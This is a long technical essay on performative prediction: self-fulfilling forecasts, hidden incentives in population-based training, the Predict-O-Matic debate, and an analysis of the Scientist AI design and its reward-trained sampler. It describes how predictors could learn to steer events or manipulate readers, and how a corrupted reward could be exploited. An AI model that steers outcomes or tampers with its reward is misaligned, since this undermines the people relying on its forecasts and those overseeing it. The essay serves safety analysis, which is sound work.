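The forecasts still affect the bank when the second term is left out. Suppose the developers first train on old records, so the predictor reports 0.4. Once the newspaper prints this, the chance of a run is 0.5. The developers retrain on the new months and the predictor reports 0.5, which raises the chance to 0.55. The next forecasts are 0.55 and 0.575, and each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 0.6.

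Oesterheld and colleagues discuss this procedure under the name repeated risk minimisation. If p_t is the current forecast, the next one is whichever *p* maximises

S(p, f(p_t))

The outcome depends on the old forecast, which is already fixed, so the best new forecast under a strictly proper rule is f(p_t). The forecasts stop changing only at a performatively stable report, which is a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which such retraining converges, and Oesterheld and colleagues later proved a similar result for repeated gradient descent on probability forecasts.

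If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the predictor reaches. In the example with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, a predictor that starts at 0.5 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 drifts up to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could be safer than maximising the score, because the training does not select a fixed point to serve any goal. The depositors could still panic, but that would be an accident of the starting forecast.

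Retraining may also never settle on one forecast. In the hospital example, when the predictor predicts a 90% risk of death, patients get extra care and only 20% die. After retraining, it predicts 20%, so patients no longer get extra care and 90% die. Full retraining would keep alternating between the two forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues find the same distinction in no-regret learning, which compares a predictor's total score with a rival's. Suppose the newspaper always prints 0.6. A rival that always reports 1 would average −0.40 in the same months, compared with −0.24 for the predictor, so the predictor has no regret on this comparison. But if the newspaper had printed the rival's forecasts instead, the rival would have averaged −0.20, which gives the predictor a regret of 0.04 a month.

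Oesterheld and colleagues use the first comparison to prove that, under some conditions, average regret tends to zero if and only if average prediction error does. The forecasts need not converge, since they could keep switching between fixed points. Other researchers have used the second comparison, under which a predictor has to find the highest-scoring report to avoid regret.

A prediction market can also come close to a fixed point even though every trader wants the highest score. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. If a hundred equally informed traders have equal capital, each controls 1% of the published forecast. In the bank example, each would report about 0.601, while a single trader with all the capital would report 1.

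### How reinforcement learning gives credit

A policy-gradient method samples different reports and makes the ones that score well more likely. It doesn't need a formula for the bank's response, because the scores already reflect that response. If the newspaper prints the predictor's forecasts, a report of 0.6 scores −0.24 on average and a report of 0.7 scores −0.23, so training moves the predictor towards 0.7. Ordinary gradient descent on the months with a forecast of 0.7 would instead lower the forecast, because runs occurred in only 65% of those months.

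However, some methods that developers call reinforcement learning do not reward influence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one in which a network assigns a probability to each option and the software draws an option at random using those probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the drawn option's probability if that option is right, and 0 minus its probability if it is wrong. The average update to the network is exactly half the update that gradient descent on the Brier score would make.

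A policy gradient gives credit for the effects of whatever it samples. If the newspaper prints the network's probabilities while the drawn option stays inside the computer, the draw cannot affect the bank, so this method is missing the same term as ordinary gradient descent. If the newspaper prints the drawn option as a headline instead, training will reward headlines that make themselves true. A language model that writes its forecast as text samples the forecast itself, so if that text were published, training would give it credit for its effects on readers.

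The incentive also depends on what training compares each answer with. *FutureWorld* and several other forecasting projects use GRPO, a method that samples several answers to the same question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Suppose the predictor gives one answer of 0.7, which the newspaper prints, and several of 0.6, which it doesn't. The chance of a run is then 0.65, and every answer has an expected score of −0.23. The printed answer gets no advantage, because its effect on the bank also raised the other answers' expected scores.

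This protection holds only if the response is weak enough. At a slope of 0.8, printing 0.7 would raise the chance to 0.68, and the printed answer would score 0.006 better than the others. Printing 0.5 would give that answer the same advantage. Training would then reinforce whichever unusual answer the newspaper printed.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing only the training method could make a system start to change its own data. They define auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. They call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn the behaviour that the incentive rewards, even with unlimited capacity and training.

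Experiments have added population-based training to ordinary learning. This method trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner can be trained only on immediate results, while the selection among learners is based on their performance over a longer period.

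In the first test, a predictor forecast two random numbers in each round. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best forecast for each. But if the predictor forecast more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. A false forecast just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the current round's squared error but removed all variation in the first number in the next round.

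The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent played against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent was supposed to defect.

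Systems trained with ordinary learning almost always passed both tests, meaning that the predictor forecast zero and the agent defected. With population-based training and a large population, the systems often failed, even though the performance measure was the same. More frequent selection made this worse.

The systems sometimes failed even when they were selected on only one round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which tends to raise its current reward. Selecting by the latest score can therefore reward a system for the effects of its earlier behaviour. The newspaper would face this problem if it kept whichever predictor scored best in March, because a version that had been alarming depositors since January might find March easier to predict.

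The same correlation sometimes caused Q-learning to misestimate rewards, even without selection among learners. In three of five runs, agents meant to count only the current reward kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Superrational reasoning could similarly lead a predictor to help its earlier and later copies, but here the estimation error was enough to produce cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. For the newspaper, this could mean moving each version of the predictor to a different bank every month. In the earlier example with three monthly questions, a version that exaggerated the January risk lost 0.01 in January and gained 0.16 in February. With swapping, another version would get the 0.16, so selection would no longer favour the exaggeration.

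Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learning. The main exceptions were small populations with very frequent selection, where the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method assumes that the copies don't influence one another, though real banks might, and it cannot remove an incentive to influence the outcome within the current month.

A third experiment simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which articles people would click. Its recommendations shifted users' interests, as in the test of path-specific objectives, and affected which users returned. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate faster, but they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users sooner. At equal accuracy, they caused more change than ordinary recommenders only when accuracy exceeded 60%, so a test on weak systems could have missed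 the effect.

Context swapping did not work well in this environment. The simulation also guaranteed that any recommender would cause some change, so the experiment shows how the training method affected the amount of change, but not how much change real recommenders cause.

### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, characters disagree about whether a powerful prediction machine would steer the world. John Maxwell (2019) argued in a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, that it would not do so by default.

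Maxwell compares the machine to a stock analyst who plans to write that a company is overvalued. The analyst realises that the article would make investors sell, so that the company would no longer be overvalued, and looks for a claim that would still be true after publication. Maxwell argues that an ordinary predictor has no such final check. It treats information about itself like any other information, and it cannot use its answer as an input before it has worked that answer out.

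Lukas Finnveden objected that if a predictor's loss depended on what happened after it answered, training would favour a predictor that found self-fulfilling answers. He and Maxwell then realised that Maxwell was imagining training on a fixed dataset, while Finnveden was imagining training on live outcomes. Finnveden added that people might train on live outcomes while believing they were still doing ordinary supervised learning.

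Because of the missing term, training on live outcomes does not by itself reward steering. Gradient descent on live outcomes would still move the bank forecast to 0.6. Finnveden recognised that this case was complicated, because gradient descent assumes that the data stay constant, and offered a clearer case in which an algorithm makes random changes in proportion to its error. It would change least where its error was small, whether or not it had caused the outcome. Finnveden expected it to search for fixed points, but in the bank example the lowest expected loss is at a forecast of 1, which is not a fixed point.

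Demski pointed out that a predictor could also come to make self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. He imagined a person who often does what the predictor forecasts. The forecasts make the person's behaviour more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. If the predictor learns to anticipate this process, it may forecast the eventual result directly, so that some of the search happens inside its own calculations.

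In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple mathematical version. A machine predicts A or B. A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The machine is designed as if its predictions had no effect. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts each one with that frequency. If it predicts B half the time, B occurs 50.5% of the time, so it starts to predict B slightly more often. Kosoy argues that it will eventually predict only B, even though A would have remained almost as predictable. The machine's predictions therefore change what happens, although nothing in this process rewards it for doing so.

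Evan Hubinger questioned Maxwell's starting assumption. He argued that if the data contain enough information about the predictor, it will need a model of itself, and the simplest network would use its own prediction machinery as that model instead of storing a second copy. Maxwell replied that having this machinery doesn't mean the network recognises itself. They did not agree, and the argument depends on how strongly training favours simple networks.

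Another commenter argued that even a crude self-model could cause trouble. Suppose the machine believes that the box on your desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. If the answer is a low number, you will rely on paper and neglect the digital copies, which makes the low number correct. Relying on paper also leads to more paperclips, so the machine predicts that the box will give the low number, and therefore gives it. The machine's mistaken belief becomes true because the machine holds it. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, also considers how a belief in exceptionally good predictors could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies.

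### What today's forecasting models learn from

Most current projects that reward language models with scoring rules use questions whose answers are already known. According to *FutureWorld*, the model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained on more than 110,000 resolved events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. *FutureWorld* also describes a 120-billion-parameter model that Jeen and others trained in 2026 on about 10,000 resolved questions. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, but it could not reward them for influencing the outcomes because the events were already settled.

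For such questions to be useful, developers have to hide the outcomes from the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by giving it only the information available before a cutoff and scoring its forecast against later events. This training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27%. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides replayable environments in which agents forecast an event on several dates.

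Some reward designs would matter more if developers used them for live, published forecasts. *AlphaBet*, for example, trains an agent to maximise its total reward across all the dates on which it forecasts an event. If the forecasts were live and published, this would create the same incentive as adding up the scores for January, February and March.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds a correctness bonus to the Brier score on questions where the model writes its own answer and states its confidence. This produced more accurate answers than the Brier score alone. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so on a resolved question the model still does best by stating its confidence honestly. But if the question is unresolved and the model's answer is published, the bonus would also directly reward the model for making its answer come true.

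*FutureWorld* comes closest to the newspaper's situation. Every evening, its agents search the web and forecast events that should be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The software stores the forecasts, collects the outcomes about 24 hours later, then calculates the rewards and updates the models. Each question gets four sampled answers, which GRPO compares.

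However, *FutureWorld* describes storing the forecasts for training, not publishing them, and a stored forecast has no obvious way to change the weather in Dallas or a football result. In this respect the agents resemble a counterfactual oracle whose answers nobody reads. The system also discards questions whose outcomes it cannot find in time, about 36% of the total over five days. If people read the forecasts, and a forecast could delay or cancel an event, this rule would let the forecast affect whether it was scored.

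None of these projects describes retraining a forecaster on outcomes that its published forecasts could have changed. Their accuracy gains are evidence that scoring-rule rewards can teach forecasting, but they cannot show whether a published forecaster would learn to influence events. The newspaper could set up such retraining by printing *FutureWorld*'s daily forecasts and leaving the rest of the training loop unchanged.

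## Does Scientist AI's training remove the incentive to influence the world?

Under the Scientist AI design, which Bengio and colleagues set out in June 2026 and revised in July, developers must not reward a predictor for how well its own published forecasts turn out. Their case that training removes the incentive to influence the world is strong for a single training run on a fixed set of records, but weaker for a series of models, each trained partly on outcomes that the previous one affected.

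### A target that the future cannot change

The central component, the Predictor, takes a question of the form "given *x*, how likely is *y*?" and answers with a probability. It is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of earlier questions, so a plan lasting several months would need some other way to carry information from one month to the next. The newspaper could provide one by accident if it quoted the previous forecast in each month's question.

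Training uses a fixed dataset. Software first labels each record as either an established fact, such as a measurement, or something that somebody said. If a depositor posts "this bank is finished", the only fact recorded is that the depositor wrote those words, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the bank was in trouble. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people say and want without learning to imitate them.

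The training target is a Bayesian posterior. A prior, P₀, gives a probability to every possible causal account of the world and favours shorter accounts. Ruling out every possible world that conflicts with the records, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, gives the posterior, Pₙ. The developers minimise a loss that is zero only when all the Predictor's answers match the posterior. (Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so training approximates it, partly with a trained sampler that proposes explanations.)

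In training procedures that reward influence, developers compare a published forecast with what happens next. Scientist AI's training instead favours the probability that the existing records support. If those records support a 0.4 chance of a bank run next month, training favours an answer of 0.4 whether or not a panic later causes the bank to fail.

### The informal rule

Bengio and colleagues also explicitly prohibit rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers (Requirement 3.36). The prohibition applies to the loss, the updates to the network and the choice among saved versions, and it covers actual, predicted and desired consequences.

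The rule forbids reinforcement learning on real published forecasts. It also covers predicted consequences, so it forbids crediting a forecast for its effect on depositors in a simulated bank.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training may penalise it for giving the wrong probability that an alarming headline will cause a bank run, but may not reward it for causing or preventing one.

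The rule also removes the most direct source of a shutdown incentive. A published forecast never receives a training score, so the developers don't have to decide what to record when an operator interrupts it, and the Predictor has no score that a shutdown could lower.

Learning is slower because the developers have to save new outcomes for a later training run instead of updating the model every day.

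### The formal rule

To state the rule mathematically, Bengio and colleagues ask whether training would proceed the same way if someone relabelled equally probable futures. A possible world is a complete history, past and future. A consequence shuffle, σ, is a one-to-one rearrangement of the possible worlds that keeps the past the same and leaves every event with the same prior probability as before. The past includes the dataset and anything that could have caused it, while the Predictor's published answers belong to the future.

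If Q(y | x) is the Predictor's answer, the Predictor is consequence-invariant when

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle and every question it can express. A loss is consequence-invariant if relabelling a predictor never changes its loss. The requirement on training is similar. If ν is the probability that an update turns one predictor into another, then

ν(σ(new) | σ(old)) = ν(new | old)

Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying the first makes future A more likely and deploying the second makes future B more likely. If a shuffle swaps A and B and turns the first predictor into the second, both must have the same loss, so somebody's preference for A cannot give the first predictor a lower loss.

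Proposition 5.3 states that the posterior itself passes this test. Its answer to any question is a ratio of two prior probabilities:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(*y*, *x* and the data) / P₀(*x* and the data)

A shuffle moves the worlds in the numerator to another set with the same total prior probability, and does the same for the denominator. It leaves the data unchanged because the data belong to the past. The relabelled question therefore has the same ratio as the original, and so the same answer.

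Passing the invariance test does not show that a predictor is accurate, since one that answers 0.5 to everything also passes. Real predictors will almost certainly fail the test during training, because they start with random errors that favour some futures over others. The formal requirement therefore applies to the training process and the loss, not to every intermediate network.

### Steering a random walk

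Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast of that chance, but always stays between one quarter and three quarters. Publishing any forecast within that range makes it correct, so a predictor could steer the counter while remaining perfectly accurate.

Now swap left and right, both in the random noise and in the published forecasts. If the prior treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely, this swap is a valid shuffle. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

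Q(right, at *z*) = 1 − Q(right, at −*z*)

The table shows some forecasts of a step to the right.

| Behaviour | At −4 | At −1 | At 0 | At 1 | At 4 | Passes the mirror test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Steer towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Steer towards the nearer of 3 and −3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
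| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

A predictor that steers towards 3 has to push right at both 1 and −1. This breaks the mirror rule, which requires a predictor that pushes right at 1 to push left at −1. A predictor that steers towards zero satisfies the rule because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

The exception allows a lot of control. In the long run, the forecasts in the second row would keep the counter within one step of zero about 78% of the time. Without steering, the counter would be about eight steps from zero, on average, after 100 turns.

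Training towards the posterior would still discourage steering towards zero, even though the symmetry allows it. If a question doesn't specify which forecast will be published, the posterior averages over all the possibilities and is 0.5 at every position, so steering towards zero would violate the accuracy requirement.

Both results depend on the prior. If the prior assigned probability 1 to the deployed system steering in one particular way, the posterior would predict that steering and would still count as consequence-invariant. More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the positions form a circle and a random offset hides where the counter starts, so no position is special and an invariant predictor cannot steer towards any of them.

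### Published answers as interventions

The Predictor has to describe a world that its own answers may change. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the published answer as a separate variable, which someone sets from outside. Researchers in causal modelling write this as do(), as in

Q(run | do(print *q*))

which is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints *q*, for whatever reason. In the bank example where the chance is 0.4 without a forecast and 0.3 + 0.5*q* with one, the correct answers are 0.4 for printing nothing, 0.5 for printing 0.4, and 0.8 for printing 1. Each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor never has to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts during training.

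*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking the Predictor what would happen if its answer were deleted. In the newspaper example, this gives 0.4, but the newspaper doesn't learn what effect printing that number would have. An intervention is also less likely to contradict the training data, because it changes only the Predictor's beliefs about the future, not about the past.

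The Predictor must still answer such questions correctly, and in March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues called evaluating them accurately an open problem. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues require future events to follow mechanisms that were already at work in the past, so the Predictor could learn how depositors react to its forecasts from how they reacted to other people's. But if depositors trusted the Predictor much more than they trusted economists, it would underestimate how strongly they would react. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

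### Keeping the future from rewriting the past

Training the Predictor on imagined outcomes could create another incentive. Suppose that, given the records, the Predictor considers depositors equally likely to be calm, with a 0.1 chance of a run, or nervous, with a 0.5 chance. Its honest forecast of a run is 0.3. Suppose the developers then draw imaginary outcomes from the Predictor's own beliefs and score its forecasts against them. Believing that depositors are calm would improve its expected Brier score from −0.21 to −0.09, because whether there is a run would be easier to predict. Training could therefore push the Predictor towards that belief without any evidence for it.

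Bengio and colleagues describe a loss that prevents this:

total loss = loss on the past + loss on the future, with beliefs about the past held fixed

The first part uses the dataset to train the Predictor's beliefs about what happened and why. The second trains its forecasts to follow from those beliefs. A stop-gradient separates the two, so training can correct a forecast that doesn't follow from the Predictor's beliefs about depositors, but cannot change those beliefs to make the forecast easier. The design also blocks training signals from passing back through a published answer, because they would give the Predictor credit for its effect on readers.

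They regard this construction as sufficient for the informal rule, but have not yet worked out whether it satisfies the formal one.

### Who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts?

Someone still has to decide what the newspaper prints. In the bank with three accurate forecasts, the Predictor can correctly report that printing 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make each one true. Separate software, called the Scaffold, then looks for values of *q* that satisfy

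*q* = Q(run | do(print *q*))

and chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can inspect. If no value satisfies the equation, the Scaffold can choose one that comes close.

One permitted criterion is the lowest predicted risk of some harm that the designers have named. If that harm is a bank run, the Scaffold would print 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits least to any particular future. On a natural reading, that answer would be 0.6, the closest of the three to even odds, and the bank would probably fail. The change between March and June therefore gave the system as a whole an explicit preference for avoiding the bank run.

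The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with publishing nothing. In the simpler bank example, printing the accurate forecast of 0.6 would raise the chance of a run from 0.4 to 0.6, an increase of about 0.81 in log-odds. With a threshold of 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold the forecast from the newspaper. This check relies on silence being safe, which it wouldn't be if depositors took a missing forecast as bad news.

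LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor has no concern for moral principles, although it can predict whether an action would violate one. The Scaffold's criteria therefore determine which outcome the system brings about. Putting that choice in readable code is better than leaving it to a scoring rule, because the newspaper can find out that the system favors calm outcomes and object. But people can write bad criteria. A Scaffold that always chose the most confident accurate forecast would bring back the preference for confident answers that proper scoring rules create, even though the Predictor did not contribute to it.

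Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether their guarantees hold when several such systems interact, as they would if two newspapers each published forecasts from their own system about the same bank.

### When the next model learns from this one

The claim is weakest for later training runs. Bengio and colleagues allow the outcomes of the first model's forecasts to enter a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary observations. They argue that the first model gains nothing by manipulating this data, because it was trained only on the earlier dataset.

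This is correct about what training rewards. If each run begins with a new random network, the first model also passes things on to later models only through the data. If the developers save money by continuing to train the old network, its learned tendencies carry over, and it becomes more important to know how they chose which networks to keep training.

Recording both the printed forecast and the outcome can also prevent the gradual drift that plain retraining produces, because the second model can then learn how depositors respond. But a Scaffold that always printed the accurate 0.6 would produce no evidence about any other forecast. The records would show that runs occurred in 60% of months, but not how much the forecast contributed.

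Influence can therefore persist without an incentive, because the second model would honestly report any extra risk that the first model's forecasts had created.

Interruptions could also distort the later dataset if the operator mostly stopped the Predictor in months that would have ended in a run. The Scientist AI design has an advantage because it models both the facts and which facts get recorded. Given information about how the operator decided when to stop it, the Predictor could correct for the missing months.

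The developers' choices are harder to deal with. Suppose LawZero built two versions of Scientist AI, published forecasts from both for a year, and continued with the design that had the better record. Like choosing among saved versions, this could reward a design for making the bank easier to predict, even if the training code included nothing about consequences.

The rule explicitly covers choosing among saved versions within a training process. Its purpose clearly extends to choosing among designs, but Bengio and colleagues do not explain how developers would enforce this over several years, or stop customers from making the same choice by buying the predictor with the best record. They also assume that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset to steer events, and they exclude such attacks from their analysis. A milder form of this engineering could happen by accident if developers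 kept adjusting how they prepared the data until the published forecasts did well.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to find a complicated harmful plan without a signal that it is getting closer. Choosing between a few designs provides very little of that signal, but it could still favour a simple behaviour, such as printing confident forecasts, that may already be common among the designs.

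### What the formal rule may miss

Bengio and colleagues say their formal requirement is strong and difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour, and that they may eventually want to relax it. They do not settle exactly how it relates to the informal rule. They argue only that one important class of violations of the informal rule would also violate the formal requirement.

That class consists of preferences between equally likely futures. A proper scoring rule instead creates a preference for whichever future is easiest to predict. Suppose developers ignored the informal rule and rewarded predictors in the random walk for the Brier scores of their published forecasts. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25, while forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 each have an expected score of about −0.19, so training would reward steering. But any predictor and its mirror image would receive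 the same reward, because the Brier rule treats left and right alike.

This reward would pass the mirror test. Repeated training runs might produce systems that push the counter right about as often as systems that push it left, so the training would be symmetrical even though each system steered the counter. Other shuffles might expose the problem, but Bengio and colleagues have not shown that they would. Within a single run, the fixed dataset, the posterior target and the informal rule provide most of the protection against this incentive.

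The formal rule may also give little protection in the case of an ordinary bank. If the chance of a run is 0.4, no shuffle can swap "run" and "no run", because their probabilities differ. A shuffle can exchange smaller parts of the future that are equally likely, but how much this protects depends on whether the Predictor's questions, which have a limited length, can describe those parts. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

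### Critics and replies

A commenter on the 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, objected to the claim that a classifier trained on log likelihood has no goals. The commenter argued that a system trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess-playing agent as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves". Similarly, if the newspaper's predictor honestly reports how depositors would react to each forecast, a few lines of code that always print the most calming forecast would make it part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic, but claim that its goals will be in the outer code, where people can check them.

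*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which also concerns the earlier proposal, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI and that the method for building it would fall short in both theory and practice. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this in the 2026 paper. They concede that exact Bayesian inference is usually impossible and that their accuracy claims hold only with enough data and computing power, but they argue that approximation errors do not by themselves create a reward for steering the world. This is convincing about incentives, though an inaccurate Predictor could still do harm by misjudging which forecasts are safe to publish.

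A more general objection is that training can produce a system that seeks influence even if it doesn't reward influence. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best fits past data probably chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules. Removing the reward for consequences doesn't answer this objection, so Bengio and colleagues rely on a separate bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

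LawZero's public descriptions vary in how much they claim. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, write that the design "removes incentives for the Predictor to manipulate people or systems" to bring about a preferred outcome. This fits a single training run that follows the informal rule, but it is too strong for a series of models whose developers can see how earlier ones performed. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) more carefully describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them.

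One proposed experiment is to train an existing language model further with the Scientist AI loss and labelled data, then compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. The full system is still in development. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars to the next phase of the work, which includes dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

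## Does training a sampler by reward bring reward-seeking back?

Scientist AI's developers may use a reward to train the part of the system that proposes explanations, even though they may not reward its Predictor for what its forecasts bring about. If depositors have begun to withdraw their money, for example, the cause could be a rumour, bad loans, or some combination of events, and there are too many possibilities for a computer to check one by one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore suggests training a neural network to propose good explanations. One method it considers is the generative flow network, which learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward.

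### Sampling explanations instead of listing them

Suppose the newspaper considers two explanations for the withdrawals. One is that a rumour is going around and will soon be forgotten. The other is that the bank has made bad loans and depositors are finding out. The posterior probability of each explanation is proportional to

prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that the explanation gives to the recorded data. The prior halves for every extra bit needed to write the explanation. If the rumour takes 2 bits and has a likelihood of 0.12, its prior times its likelihood is 0.03. If the bad loans take 4 bits and have a likelihood of 0.16, the product is 0.01. Multiplying both products by 100 gives rewards of 3 and 1, and dividing by their total gives posterior probabilities of 75% and 25%.

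With more realistic explanations, the total has too many terms to add up. Methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo avoid calculating it by moving step by step from one explanation to another, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes them as potentially very slow and inaccurate. Amortized inference does most of the computation during training. The network learns to produce approximate samples directly, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for each question.

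Sampling also retains less likely explanations. If the rumour implies a 0.1 chance of a bank run and the bad loans imply 0.9, the average weighted by the posterior is 0.30. A system that kept only the most likely explanation would report 0.1. The paper describes this as a safety advantage, because a system that averages over explanations still accounts for a danger that only some of them predict.

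### How trajectory balance trains the network

A generative flow network builds an object in steps. It assigns a probability to every possible next step, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers have used these networks to design molecules one building block at a time, with a reward based on how strongly the finished molecule is predicted to bind to a protein. To build an explanation, the network could add one statement at each step.

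Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a loss that compares the whole sequence of steps with the final reward. If there is only one way to build each object, the loss is

(log(Z · P / R))²

Here *P* is the probability of the sequence, *R* is the reward, and *Z* is the network's learned estimate of the total reward.

Suppose *Z* starts at 2 and the network picks each explanation half the time. For the bad loans, *Z* · P is 1, which equals the reward, so the loss is zero. For the rumour, *Z* · P is also 1 but the reward is 3, so the loss is about 1.21. Training raises both *Z* and the probability of the rumour until *Z* · P equals the reward for both explanations. This happens only when *Z* is 4 and the probabilities are 75% for the rumour and 25% for the bad loans, so the network learns the total reward without anyone adding it up.

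The bad-loans explanation contains two statements, which the network could add in either order. If each order separately matched a reward of 1, the network would choose this explanation 40% of the time. The full loss corrects for this:

(log(Z · P_F / (R · P_B)))²

P_F is the probability of building the object by a particular route, and P_B is the probability of following that route in reverse when taking the finished object apart. If P_B is one half for each order, each order matches a reward of one half, and the network again samples the explanation 25% of the time. Whitammer and colleagues prove that a network samples exactly in proportion to the reward if its loss is zero on every complete route.

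A network can have zero loss on the routes it tries and still miss good explanations. Suppose it soon starts choosing the rumour every time, with *Z* at 3. Its loss on the rumour is zero, and if training uses only the network's own choices, it never tries the bad loans or discovers the mistake. Developers try to prevent this collapse by making the choices more random during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the problem to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. It suggests giving the system every human theory as a candidate, so that it at least doesn't overlook an explanation scientists have already proposed.

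### What happens when the reward is wrong

The same paper warns that a system trained to maximise reward could learn to tamper with it. The reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a system that understood this could get the most reward by overwriting it. The paper contrasts reward maximisation with reward matching, in which the system learns to find all the ways to earn a high reward instead of settling on one.

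But matching a reward does not protect against tampering. Suppose the text of one proposed explanation triggers a bug that makes the likelihood program register a reward of 96. The rewards for all the explanations then total 100, so the sampler picks the corrupting text 96% of the time. The table compares this error with others in an invented example.

| Available options | What a maximiser picks | What a proportional sampler picks |
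|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 3 and 1 | The 3, always | The 3, 75% of the time |
| The same, plus a corrupting option that registers 96 | The corrupting option, always | The corrupting option, 96% of the time |
| The same two, plus a worthless option that registers 4 | The worthless option, always | The worthless option, 50% of the time |
| The same two, plus 1,000 worthless options that each register 0.01 | The 3, always | Some worthless option, 71% of the time |

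A sampler is safer than a maximiser when one bad option has a slightly inflated reward, but more vulnerable when many bad options do, because the probabilities of choosing them add up.

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives some protection against forged likelihoods. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so if separate, trusted code calculates the prior, the product for a 10-bit explanation cannot exceed 1/1,024. If two honest explanations have products of 0.03 and 0.01, the sampler would pick the forged one about 2% of the time. But honest likelihoods shrink as the dataset grows. An explanation that gives each of 100 records a probability of one half has a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁰, so a forged likelihood of 1 would easily outweigh the penalty for a few extra bits.

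This weakens one of the arguments in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The paper argues that the posterior should give less weight to explanations with hidden goals, because 10 extra bits of instructions for a hidden goal would reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024 and probably also make the explanation fit the data less well. That is reasonable as long as the program measures the fit correctly.

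The paper also argues that more computing power brings a sampler closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it can help a maximiser discover tampering. But if the reward is corrupted, a perfectly trained sampler converges on the corrupted probabilities. The randomness that developers add to prevent collapse also makes the network more likely to come across the corrupting option.

### What the link to reinforcement learning implies

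A variant of reinforcement learning, called entropy-regularised, adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choices are. If choosing an object earns log R, the policy maximises

expected log R + λ × entropy

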